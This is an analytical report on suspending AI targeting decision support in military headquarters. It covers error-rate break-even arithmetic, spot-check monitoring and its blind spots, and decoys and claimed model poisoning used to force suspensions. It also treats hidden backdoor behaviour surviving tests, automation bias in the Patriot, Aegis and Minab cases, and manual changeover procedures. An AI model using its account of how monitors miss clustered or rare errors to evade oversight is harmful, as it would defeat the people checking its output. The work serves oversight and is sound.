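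T × M − K > T × A.

Some invented figures show how this works. The AI-assisted cell produces 40 recommendations an hour. The manual cell produces 8, and 3 per cent of those are wrong. Each correct recommendation adds 1 point and each wrong one subtracts 10. The manual cell therefore gains 7.76 points an hour from correct recommendations and loses 2.40 to errors, for a net value of 5.36. If the AI-assisted cell's error rate is e, its hourly net value is 40 − 440e. The two are equal when e is about 7.9 per cent. Above that rate, the manual cell has the higher net value, before accounting for any losses from the changeover.

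The changeover raises the error rate at which switching to manual work breaks even. If the changeover loses 20 points, switching is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above 8.3 per cent with 12 hours left, or above 9.0 per cent with four hours left. With less time than that, the chief should consider stopping use of the AI without starting manual work. This is better than continuing with the AI when its error rate is above 9.1 per cent, because it then does more harm than good. Manual work needs about 3.7 hours to make up the points lost in the changeover, so a chief with two hours left and a 12 per cent error rate should stop acting on the detector's output and not start a full manual search, unless going without a search would put someone in danger.

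These results depend heavily on the penalty assigned to an error. If a wrong recommendation loses 5 points, the break-even rate before changeover losses is 13.9 per cent, and if it loses 20, the rate is 4.4 per cent. Above about 32 points, even the manual cell does net harm, and nobody should act on either kind of recommendation without a further check. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) similarly says that whether a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. A recommendation to strike falls between the two, so the commander should set the values separately for each function.

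At the 7.9 per cent break-even point, the AI-assisted cell makes about three wrong recommendations an hour, while the manual cell makes one roughly every four hours. The formula rates the two cells equally because the AI also finds many more real targets. Some people will reject this trade-off because a person who might die from a wrong recommendation gains nothing from the correct ones. That is a serious objection to using the calculation to decide whom to attack, but a much weaker one to using it for fuel forecasts. However, a launcher that the manual cell misses may also kill people, and they have as strong a claim as those a mistaken strike would kill. Writing the values down will not settle this disagreement, but it will show which judgement the commander has made.

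### What spot checks can detect

The formula requires an error rate, which the cell has to estimate. Suppose analysts check 20 randomly chosen recommendations each hour and the cell suspends the detector if at least four are wrong. The table shows how often the cell would suspend it if each recommendation had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| True error rate | AI's net value per hour | Rule trips in one hour | Rule trips within 12 hours | One-hour chance if the limit were three errors |
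|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.0 | 1.6% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| 8% | 4.8 | 7% | 58% | 21% |
| 12% | −12.8 | 21% | 94% | 44% |
| 25% | −70.0 | 77% | Over 99% | 91% |

The rule triggers quickly after a collapse, but at an 8 per cent error rate it has only a 7 per cent chance of triggering in any given hour. Missing that rate does little harm by itself, because 8 per cent is barely past the break-even point. A 12 per cent rate matters more, because the detector is then doing net harm and the rule takes nearly five hours on average to trigger.

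Sampling is worst at catching rare but terrible errors. If one recommendation in 200 puts a protected building on the list, the detector makes such a mistake about every five hours, but an hour's sample has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing one. Even if the sample did contain one, a single error would be well below the limit of four. One serious unexplained error therefore has to be a mandatory trigger.

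Lowering the limit from four errors to three would catch more bad detectors, but it would also raise the share of 12-hour shifts in which a healthy detector with a 5 per cent error rate sets off a false alarm from 17.5 to 61 per cent. With a limit of four, if every false alarm led to four hours of manual work, each would lose about 71 points. That averages roughly 12 points a shift, out of the 216 that the healthy detector would otherwise produce, which seems an acceptable loss. A higher headquarters would see many more alarms, however. If ten cells used the same rule on separate samples, at least one would report a false alarm in about 85 per cent of shifts, so the division could infer very little from one brigade's alarm.

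Twenty checks an hour is also too many for the imaginary cell. At ten minutes per independent check, they would take 200 of the 240 minutes that its four analysts have in an hour. One analyst working on nothing else could do six checks an hour, and would need more than three hours to finish a sample of 20.

Adding up checks over a longer period helps. In 240 checks over 12 hours, a detector with a 5 per cent error rate would reach a limit of 18 errors only 6 per cent of the time, and one with an 8 per cent rate would reach it 65 per cent of the time. But the chief would get this result only at the end of the shift, after the detector with the 8 per cent rate had made about 38 wrong recommendations. If the chief also looked at the running total every hour and stopped whenever it seemed high, there would be more false alarms.

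*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this problem. People check a few outputs, a second model judges many more, and the method uses the human checks to estimate and correct the second model's average error. It raises an alarm only when a cautious low estimate of the current error rate exceeds a cautious high estimate of the normal rate by more than a set tolerance. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks at the results. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that applies the same idea to regular batches, but each batch needs enough human checks for the statistical guarantee to hold, and six an hour may be too few.

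The method still needs data. With 200 test cases and 95 per cent confidence, the simplest margin that Zhang and colleagues give for the normal error rate is 8.7 percentage points, which is wider than the gap between a good detector and a harmful one in the example above. Their own method uses a tighter margin. They also average the error rate over the whole monitoring period, which hides sudden failures. If a detector runs for 20 hours with 5 per cent errors and its error rate then jumps to 25 per cent, the average does not pass 7.9 per cent until the fourth hour after the jump. A headquarters should measure errors over a recent window, as Zheng and colleagues do in their version for continuous monitoring, and start a new count whenever the weather or the model changes.

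### Clusters, late answers and the law

The percentages in the table assume that errors are independent, but in practice errors often cluster. If every error happens during one hour of snow, spot checks will almost certainly catch the problem. Errors that cluster in one place are harder to detect. Suppose one valley produces two of the 40 recommendations each hour, and both are always wrong while the rest are correct. No sample can contain more than two errors, so the count will never reach a limit of four, even though the detector can't be trusted in that valley. The staff should therefore count errors separately by sector, target type and sensor, and take extra samples from places that produce few recommendations.

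To estimate how many launchers the detector misses, an analyst also has to search some of the images that it left empty.

The staff may wait a long time to learn whether a detection was correct. In the Minab case, Cohen reports, the first two stages of damage assessment were complete within a week, but the third, a fuller review of all the intelligence, had not begun by early July. An error rate based on damage reports may therefore show how the detector performed last week rather than how it performs now. Analysts checking current images can give an answer sooner, but they also make mistakes. If they wrongly rejected 16 per cent of correct detections, in line with the Pentagon's figure for analysts' accuracy, even a perfect detector would trigger the rule in about 40 per cent of hours. Analysts with more time and a second source should make fewer mistakes, and a second analyst should check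 every supposed error before the chief counts it.

A commander may not order an attack known to be unlawful, whatever the formula shows. The formula helps choose between two ways of working, and a favourable score for the AI is not evidence about a particular building. If one of 40 targets turns out to be a clinic, the validity of the other 39 does not justify striking it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a duty that applies to each attack. The ICRC says that relying on a single system's output for a legal assessment is unlikely to meet the obligation to consider all available information. A unit may therefore have to confirm a target independently even when the detector's error rate is well below the break-even point.

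### When the enemy wants a suspension

In the invented example, an enemy could use decoys to trigger a suspension cheaply. A detector that is working normally makes 40 recommendations an hour, two of them wrong. If the enemy sets up ten inflatable launchers and the detector marks them all, it makes 50 recommendations, 12 of them wrong. That error rate of 24 per cent trips the four-error rule about 74 per cent of the time. The decoys would therefore probably reduce the cell from 40 real or supposed targets an hour to 8.

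The alarm is not exactly false, because the detector really is making mistakes, but the rule gives a decoy in an empty field the same weight as a school bus. A strike on the decoy may waste only a shell. If the cell deducts 1 point for each decoy and still deducts 10 for each of the two ordinary errors, the AI-assisted work is worth 8 points an hour, slightly more than manual work even if the manual searchers never fall for a decoy. If it deducted 10 points for every error, the AI-assisted work would appear to lose 82 points an hour. The cell should therefore count suspected decoys separately and give them their own value. This will not always favour the detector, since each wasted missile may matter a great deal to a force that has few.

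False claims of compromise may be even easier to produce than decoys. An enemy could announce that it had poisoned a model, or leave an obvious but harmless trace on a server, in the hope that a mandatory trigger would shut down the platform. The ICRC says that in conflict a force must always expect both attacks on its models and ordinary deception. The force should not ignore such a claim, but the claim alone should lead only to level 1 while the technical officer looks for one of the listed signs. If the officer finds none within a set period, the detector can return to normal use.

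The exact thresholds should be secret, and the commander should change them from time to time. Suspending by sector also helps, so that decoys in one valley do not deprive the cell of AI support everywhere. Before an operation, an exercise team should try to provoke a suspension and measure how much work the staff loses. If the team can trigger a suspension every night with a few decoys, the procedure needs milder first steps or a faster restart. Raising every threshold would be a poor response, because it would also keep a detector in use when it had really failed.

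### Conditions for a restart

The conditions for restarting a system should depend on why it was suspended. *The Epistemic Suite* (2025), a method for examining AI-generated claims, lifts a suspension only after someone has addressed the recorded reasons for it, and does not count rephrasing a prompt as doing so. In the snow case, the cell could restart the detector when the developers supply a better version, when the snow melts, or immediately in sectors without snow. If nobody can find the cause, the detector should return only at level 1, because the fault may recur without warning.

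Suspected tampering needs a different remedy, since a model can pass its tests and still have a hidden behaviour. The technical officer should install either a different model or a copy made before the earliest possible intrusion, and close the route the intruder used. If the tampering may have happened during training, an older copy from the same supplier may have the same problem.

After a repair, the staff tests the detector on recent cases from the conditions that caused trouble. With a permanent test set, the staff can quickly find an update that has broken something. *AEGIS*, a system for governing updates to medical AI, assesses each version of a sepsis model on the same held-out data from 4,067 patients and rejects a version that finds less than 65 per cent of the true cases. But a permanent set is not sufficient, because the detector that failed in the snow would pass a test on summer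 images. The cell should save images whose contents its analysts have established, including those the detector got wrong, and keep some from the developers so that they cannot simply fit the repair to the test.

The standard for resuming AI decision support should be stricter than the standard for suspending it. Otherwise, a headquarters operating near the limit could switch back and forth, losing time and effort with each changeover. The same problem arises in the Simplex architecture, which switches a machine between a high-performance controller and a safer one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) returns control to the high-performance controller only inside a tighter boundary than the safety limit, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also requires a minimum settling time.

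For the detector, a reasonable test would be at most two errors in 60 recent cases. A detector with a true error rate of 2 per cent would pass 88 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a detector with a 5 per cent rate, 13 per cent for one with an 8 per cent rate and 2 per cent for one with a 12 per cent rate. The test would therefore fail a detector with a 5 per cent rate more often than not, although it would be well worth using under the formula. The cell could let a detector that narrowly fails return at level 1. It should not keep repeating the test with new cases until the detector passes, because a detector with an 8 per cent rate would pass at least once in three attempts about a third of the time.

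The last stage is a trial alongside manual work. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) describes a shadow trial in which people make each decision without seeing the AI's answer, and someone then compares the two. It marks every disagreement as a task that needs a human. This is cautious, but it counts against the AI even when the person was wrong, so in a headquarters a third analyst should settle disagreements. Launchers that only the searchers found are ones the detector missed, while marks that only the detector made may be either false alarms or targets that the searchers overlooked. At 8 manual recommendations an hour, a four-hour trial gives only 32 human decisions to compare, which is enough to reveal a gross failure but not to distinguish a 5 per cent error rate from 8 per cent.

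If the trial goes well, whoever holds restart authority can return the detector to level 1 for an hour and then to normal use, with extra spot checks for the rest of the shift. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating alert thresholds after a model update or a major change in conditions. A repaired detector therefore needs its own record of normal errors. Until it has one, a rise from 5 to 8 per cent will be even harder to notice.

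## Why people fail to stop a system in time

Even when a unit has a signed delegation, sensible triggers and a strict restart test, a faulty system can stay in use because nobody gives the order to stop it. The best-documented military case predates today's AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews shot down two allied aircraft that their air-defense system had misidentified, although they could have held their fire.

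### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army uses Patriot to find aircraft and missiles by radar and shoot them down. Patriot is a weapon, not decision support, but in some of its modes a person acts on a label supplied by software, much as an analyst does in a targeting cell. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how much the crew can leave to the machine. In manual identification, an operator identifies each radar contact from its position, speed, emissions and response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In automatic identification, the software does this. In semiautomatic engagement, the software also ranks the threats, and the operator fires. In automatic engagement, the system fires by itself unless the operator stops it.

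Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches, two of which brought down allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three airmen died. The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming towards them. The Tornado did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had no way of knowing that, and if a missile really had been coming, it could have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed them while they waited.

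In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found a series of human and machine failures and faulted the displays, software, protocols and whole operating philosophy. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and made it the default in its 2002 guidance. Critics said the training relied on "rote drills" and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also taught people to trust it.

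Requiring human approval did not prevent mistaken Patriot attacks in 2003. In some of the incidents the system was in semiautomatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a contact that the software had misidentified. The F-18 was lost after the Army had introduced new measures meant to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. That seems right, because an operator who has only the software's label to go on can delay an attack but has little basis for judging whether it is correct.

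The Navy's Aegis system has much the same range of automation, up to firing without human input, but the Navy gives people more to do. Crews can turn on each automatic identification function separately. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a contact, and they can do the work by hand even while the software is doing it. A 1991 training manual warned them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty. To suspend one function at a time, a headquarters also needs functions it can turn off separately and people who are already doing the task.

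Yet the same manual told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply did not come. Distrust of the equipment did not make them slower to fire. In July 1988, while fighting Iranian vessels, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people.

Writers disagree about why the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, says Aegis marked the airliner with a fighter's icon and automation bias was a primary cause. The Navy's investigation fits the first account better, because the ship's recordings showed a climbing aircraft sending a civilian code. The crew had accurate information but misread it while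 believing they were under attack.

Kahn and colleagues' comparison of two systems establishes that a service's training and default settings can decide how people use nearly identical technology. It also makes it hard to believe that training people to be generally trusting or generally sceptical will make them stop a system at the right moment. But two systems and a handful of disasters cannot show which service had the safer approach. The comparison does not count how often either crew judged ambiguous contacts correctly, and a ship in a narrow strait faces different conditions from a battery in the desert.

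### An experiment with cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured over-reliance on AI experimentally by testing about 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI tended to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

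Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then saw an opinion from a supposed teammate, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Half of the opinions were deliberately wrong. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against what they had seen.

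| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. They were also much better at the task, but the gap remains when the researchers adjust for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Training is a plausible explanation, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one American course, and they took the test three years after the public sample, which came from nine countries.

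The researchers also conclude that people in both groups were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. They counted participants as discounting good advice in 44 per cent of all rounds, which is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice, since only about half the advice was correct. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who had already recognised the aircraft, and then heard the AI agree, seems to count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. Some participants surely did reject good advice, but we cannot tell how many from this experiment.

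Kahn and colleagues also told participants that some advisers had "undergone extensive testing" and that others were still in testing. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of the opinions from advisers described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent of those from the others. Members of the public barely distinguished between the two. The researchers interpreted the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was reasonable given what the cadets knew. But both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, so the descriptions were no guide to accuracy. Because people who pay attention to test results are easier to mislead with bad ones, a supplier's optimistic claim could do more harm among trained officers than among people who ignore such claims.

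Nobody in the experiment could switch the AI off, and no commander was waiting for targets. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation. An error of omission happens when people fail to act because the software raised no alert, for example when a detector misses a launcher in a wood and nobody searches there. The cadets' low error rate does not cover errors of omission, which may have mattered more in the deadliest case of 2026.

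### The school at Minab

The American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war has become the main example in arguments about military AI, although the public still doesn't know what part AI played. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from Crust News, a site hostile to the administration, gives a local prosecutor's final count of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, which is lower than the Iranian state media figure. Citing Bloomberg, it adds that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to the defense secretary wanted to hold it until after the November elections. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the report was still unpublished on 26 November. Every detailed account of the cause therefore relies largely on unnamed officials.

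*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the fullest of these accounts, a Bloomberg investigation. The summary appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline goes further than the evidence. Officials involved in the review blamed old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and over-reliance on AI under time pressure. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike. Some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

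If that is accurate, those people made an error of omission, because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a way to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. This change is not an admission of fault, but the staff and the supplier seem to have had different ideas of what the product did. A dependency map ought to reveal such a misunderstanding before a war.

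CNN's sources, by contrast, say that commanders bypassed warnings. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in the target database but not in Maven. The remedy depends on what happened, because better software can add a missing alert, but if commanders ignored an alert, the military needs a rule about who may do so.

The reports also differ on how the school became a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as saying that Maven recommended the site. Semafor reports that the compound was probably already on a list the military had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Maven may have only retrieved and ranked an old entry.

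If Central Command had suspended AI ranking the night before the war, the false record would still have been in the database, and planners working by hand would have found it there. They would have got through fewer targets, so the school might have dropped off the first day's list, or somebody might have had time to look at it properly. But it might equally have stayed near the top, since planners took the site for a naval base and President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority.

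Level 1, with its independent confirmation, would have had a better chance of catching the error, but only if the confirmation used a recent image. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. A UN fact-finding mission called the school "clearly identifiable", though the State Department does not consider the mission's report credible. The Decoder reports that people had reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and that it is unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

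Suspending all AI could even have removed a safeguard. Semafor's sources say that a reviewer who noticed something odd would normally have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images of the site. That check would not have been available during a full suspension.

A suspension would have been most useful after the strike. The New Arab reports that, according to one source who spoke to CNN, officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. Most of the campaign's targets had not yet been struck. Central Command could have stopped all strikes based on records of similar age until someone checked them, but it is not publicly known whether it did anything like this. Cohen reports that it restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although the information might have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. A US official told Cohen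 that the later delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. That may explain why the full report took so long, but commanders could have been warned about old records before it was finished.

In an opinion article for Foreign Policy in Focus, Hudson wants Congress to create a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension. After Minab, such a rule would have had to cover old target records as well as the AI.

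### Why the order does not come

Speed is the most obvious reason. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, and staffs in the Iran campaign reportedly did in minutes what had once taken hours. Annett and Giordano point out that when the tempo is fast, people are also tempted to skip the continuing checks on whether the system works. A cell chief needs the error rates and unexplained cases from those checks to justify a suspension, so a busy headquarters can lose its evidence of failure when failure is most likely to matter.

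Staffs can also lose information that does not come from the system. Annett and Giordano describe a loop in which a headquarters judges the results of its decisions with the same data that led to them. In the timber lorry example, the detector labelled the lorry as a launcher and the evening summary repeated the label. If the staff then orders a strike, software may compare images the next morning and report a launcher destroyed. The commander now has three reports that agree but all depend on one mistake, and none of them gives a reason to suspend the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that people are more inclined to accept output that fits their expectations. On a front where launchers are the main threat, staff are likely to expect them.

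Responsibility is also split among several groups. At Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency oversaw the database, Central Command reviewed the targets, senior commanders approved the strikes, and Palantir supplied software but disclaimed responsibility for the data. Each could believe that checking the age of the record was someone else's job. A staff officer who expects Maven to raise an alert has, in effect, left the check to software that may never have been set up to do it.

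Fear of blame could also lead an officer to put off suspending a system, even if no one has threatened a penalty. Psychological research cited in the cadet study by Kahn and colleagues has found that people judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. Leaving a detector on feels like inaction, while suspending it is an action that can be traced to a particular person and time. If a detector is left running and contributes to a missile strike on a lorry, the blame is spread among the analyst, the commander, the developers and bad luck.

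Real penalties make this worse. Cohen reports that General Jeffrey Kruse lost his job as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after an assessment by his agency contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The case did not involve AI, and Cohen's account does not prove that the assessment was the only reason. But officers who read about it have reason to think that unwelcome findings carry risk.

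### What might make people act

The best-supported remedy is to give people evidence from outside the system and a reason to look at it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs prompt people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that oversimplify or demand too much effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. If a model marks a launcher in a wood, a second picture of the wood may therefore help the operator more than the model's written explanation.

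It may also matter whether people see the advice before forming their own opinion. In the aircraft experiment, everyone gave an answer before hearing the advice. On a Maven screen, the yellow box is already there when the analyst first looks. The cadets' error rate may therefore be close to the best a real cell could achieve, but the study cannot show how much the order matters because nobody in it saw the advice first. A cell could hide the boxes on a small sample of images until an analyst has recorded an opinion. This would take time, but the sample would also supply the random checks that the triggers depend on.

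A named challenger is someone on each shift assigned to look for reasons the output might be wrong. The evidence that this helps is much weaker. Crootof describes a Pentagon program, begun in 2022, that hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, and that special operations succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. These findings suggest that looking for misidentification justifies a full-time job. They don't show that one sceptic in a targeting cell would catch it, and many other things changed during that war.

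Several people on the Vincennes were working on identification, but the false report of a descending fighter still prevailed. A challenger who hears only the cell's summary is likely to accept it too. The challenger should be someone who can open the original images and reports and is not responsible for how many targets the cell produces.

Practice with planted errors has somewhat better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After three weeks of accurate output, analysts have little reason to keep checking closely. The criticism of Patriot training is consistent with this, and the British board found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

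An exercise team could put a yellow box on a lorry, delete the clinic from a summary, and remove the box from a real launcher. It would then record who noticed and how long they took to order level 1. The missing box is the most important test, because the cadet experiment did not cover errors of omission. The team should also include correct but surprising output and score every wrongful rejection. Otherwise analysts will learn that rejecting output is always safe, and the exercise will replace over-reliance with under-reliance. Airport security services already project images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens during normal work. A targeting cell should instead keep planted errors on a separate copy of the system, so that no fake launcher can reach a real strike list.

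Protection for people who stop a system has the least direct evidence behind it. Research on blame suggests that a promise not to punish them will help only partly, because an officer may still feel responsible for what happens during the suspension. A better approach may be to require a recorded decision to continue, rather than one to stop. When a mandatory trigger occurs, the software could move the function to level 1 automatically, and an officer would have to sign an order and give a reason to keep using it normally.

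Protection from reprisal also does not help when a commander has the authority to stop but prefers to carry on, as CNN's sources describe at Minab. A required signature would not prevent such a commander from continuing, but higher headquarters would see a list of the warnings the commander had overridden, preferably before the strikes.

Under this rule, people can still sign hundreds of overrides as thoughtlessly as they click through any other alert. The remedy is to do most of the checking before the operation. Suppose 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets had records past their age limit, and an analyst needed ten minutes to compare each with a recent image. The work would take one analyst 50 hours, or a team of 12 a little over four hours. For buildings that had been on a list for years, a headquarters could have found that time before the first strike.

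## Changing over and carrying on by hand

When someone orders a suspension, the staff must move the work from software to people while the battle goes on. This changeover, or reversion, is harder than after an outage, when the screens go dark and everyone knows the system is down. After a detector is suspended, the screens stay lit, and its earlier marks have already reached target lists, summaries and perhaps the guns.

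### The first hour and a half

Suppose it starts snowing at 04:00 in the northern sector of the imaginary targeting cell. At 06:00 the cell's chief orders a level 2 suspension of vehicle detection in that sector. The detector made 80 recommendations in those two hours, and 40 of them are on the target list. Four analysts are on shift.

| Time | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Announce the suspension, its level and the time the fault began | Chief of the cell |
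| 06:01 | Stop new detections from reaching screens and other software | Technical officer |
| 06:03 | Mark every list, map and summary that used detections made since 04:00 | Operations clerk |
| 06:05 | Recheck or withdraw pending nominations, earliest strike first | Four analysts |
| 06:05 | Save the logs and the last trusted picture | Technical officer |
| 06:10 | Tell neighbouring units and higher headquarters | Duty officer |
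| 06:15 | Cut the planned rate of attacks | Commander |
| 06:25 | Start the manual search | Three analysts |
| 07:25 | Report that manual work is running, and how fast | Chief of the cell |

A strike due within minutes cannot wait its turn, so someone should call the guns about it before doing anything else.

The announcement of a suspension needs to specify which function has stopped, where, at what level, and from what time its output is suspect. USAREUR-AF's *TM-40B — Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2026), a manual for artillery and air-defense staffs in the US Army's European and African command, is marked on its cover as an unofficial draft. It has the staff announce, "MSS is degraded — execute backup procedures." This wording leaves out those details, so it is enough only when everyone can see that the system is down.

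The detector may still have an influence after it is turned off. For example, a report that someone set up in Maven the week before may still collect detections at 07:00. The technical officer should hide the detector's output but leave the model running, because shutting it down could erase records that would help explain the fault.

Marking existing products is probably the step most likely to fail, because much AI output carries no sign of its origin. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports a partial solution at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the Pentagon and the intelligence services. The agency automatically puts a "machine-generated" label on intelligence products that no person has touched. The label also shows whether software analysed the image, distributed the product or did both. This helps with finished products, but probably much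 less once an analyst copies a sentence into a summary, because the label isn't copied with it and the summary is no longer entirely machine-made.

Numbers are even harder to trace. Suppose the 05:00 intelligence summary counts nine launchers in the northern sector, five of which are actually snow-covered rocks, and a supply officer uses that figure to decide how many rockets to send forward. Nobody who reads the supply plan at noon will be able to tell that it relied on those detections. Searching for labels would miss the plan, so a better method is for the clerk to list everything the headquarters has issued since 04:00, mark it all as suspect, and clear each document once its author confirms what went into it. This will also flag some sound documents, so the clerk should check first the documents that could lead to a strike.

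If eight of the 40 doubtful targets are due for attack before 07:00, the four analysts can check those eight by 06:25, taking ten minutes per target. Three of them then start searching by hand while the fourth checks the other 32, which takes until 11:45. Any target that hasn't been checked by the time its strike is due has to come off the list.

Taking a target off Maven's list may not cancel the attack. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven can send target assignments and fire orders directly to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which the Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery. A mission already sent to AFATDS could remain active there. The fires officer should call the people who direct the guns and have them read the cancellation back.

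To save the last trusted picture, the staff has to know when the data stopped being reliable. The draft manual tells a cell recovering from an outage to find the "last-known-good time", when Maven's data were last accurate. In an outage, that is roughly when the screens froze. In the snow case it is 04:00, two hours before the order, and the staff may need a weather report to identify that time.

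Suppose the cell prints its target and no-strike lists every four hours, most recently at 02:00 and 06:00. The 06:00 target list contains the doubtful detections, so the staff should go back to the 02:00 list and add by hand the targets that people have found by other means since then. They should keep using the newest no-strike list, though, because someone may have added a clinic at 03:00. Under the draft manual, staff give the targeting officer the most recent printed target list, which is right for an outage but wrong when the model has been making errors that nobody noticed.

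The message telling the neighbours that the detector is off should include the time the fault began, so that they can identify the suspect detections they copied between 04:00 and 06:00. The neighbours may also depend on the cell for something nobody has thought of. In December 2019 the 618th Air Operations Center in Illinois, which directs the US Air Force's cargo and refuelling aircraft around the world, worked for 24 hours as if it had lost its networks. Air Force Times' *What happens if the Air Force's command center for all its tankers* (2019) reports that the planners discovered within a few hours that other air operations centres sometimes had nobody with the authority to request diplomatic clearances, which let aircraft cross another country's airspace.

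If the commander doesn't slow the tempo and 40 requests an hour keep arriving while the cell handles 8, there will be 128 waiting after four hours. People under that pressure are likely to shorten their checks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders used to capable decision support may underestimate how many people and how much time judgement still takes, which would leave a force less able to cope when the AI fails.

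Manual work can also seem to have started when it hasn't. Two analysts may search the same valley while nobody searches the next one, so the chief should assign areas by name. The chief should report manual work as running only after an hour of confirmed nominations, and the report should include the hourly rate and the areas that nobody is searching. A commander who heard at 06:25 only that manual procedures were in effect would not know how many targets to expect.

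Returning to AI support is another changeover. Lieutenant General Jon Thomas, then deputy commander of the headquarters above the 618th, said taking missions back was as difficult as handing them over. The draft Maven manual gives artillery cells two hours after service returns to enter the fire missions, damage reports, ammunition counts and boundary changes they recorded on paper. Until they finish, Maven may show a destroyed launcher as a live target, and its AI may rank it for attack.

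### A PACE plan for nominating targets

A unit works down its PACE plan from the primary means to the alternate, the contingency and the emergency. The draft Maven manual has such a plan for each artillery data task. For the target list, the primary means is Maven's targeting module, followed by a shared drive, a printed list and finally voice. That plan gets the list to the people who need it, but all four means could deliver the same false target. A plan for suspending AI therefore also needs other ways to find and judge targets. The table gives such a plan for the imaginary cell. A real unit would replace the hourly outputs in the table with its own exercise results.

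| Means | How the cell nominates targets | Nominations an hour | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The main detector marks vehicles; analysts accept or reject the marks | 40 | Can fail silently in untested conditions |
| Alternate | A second supplier's model marks vehicles; analysts confirm each mark from another source | Up to 24 | May share the main detector's faults |
| Contingency | Analysts search named areas by eye and fill in a standard form | 8 | Most of the sector goes unsearched |
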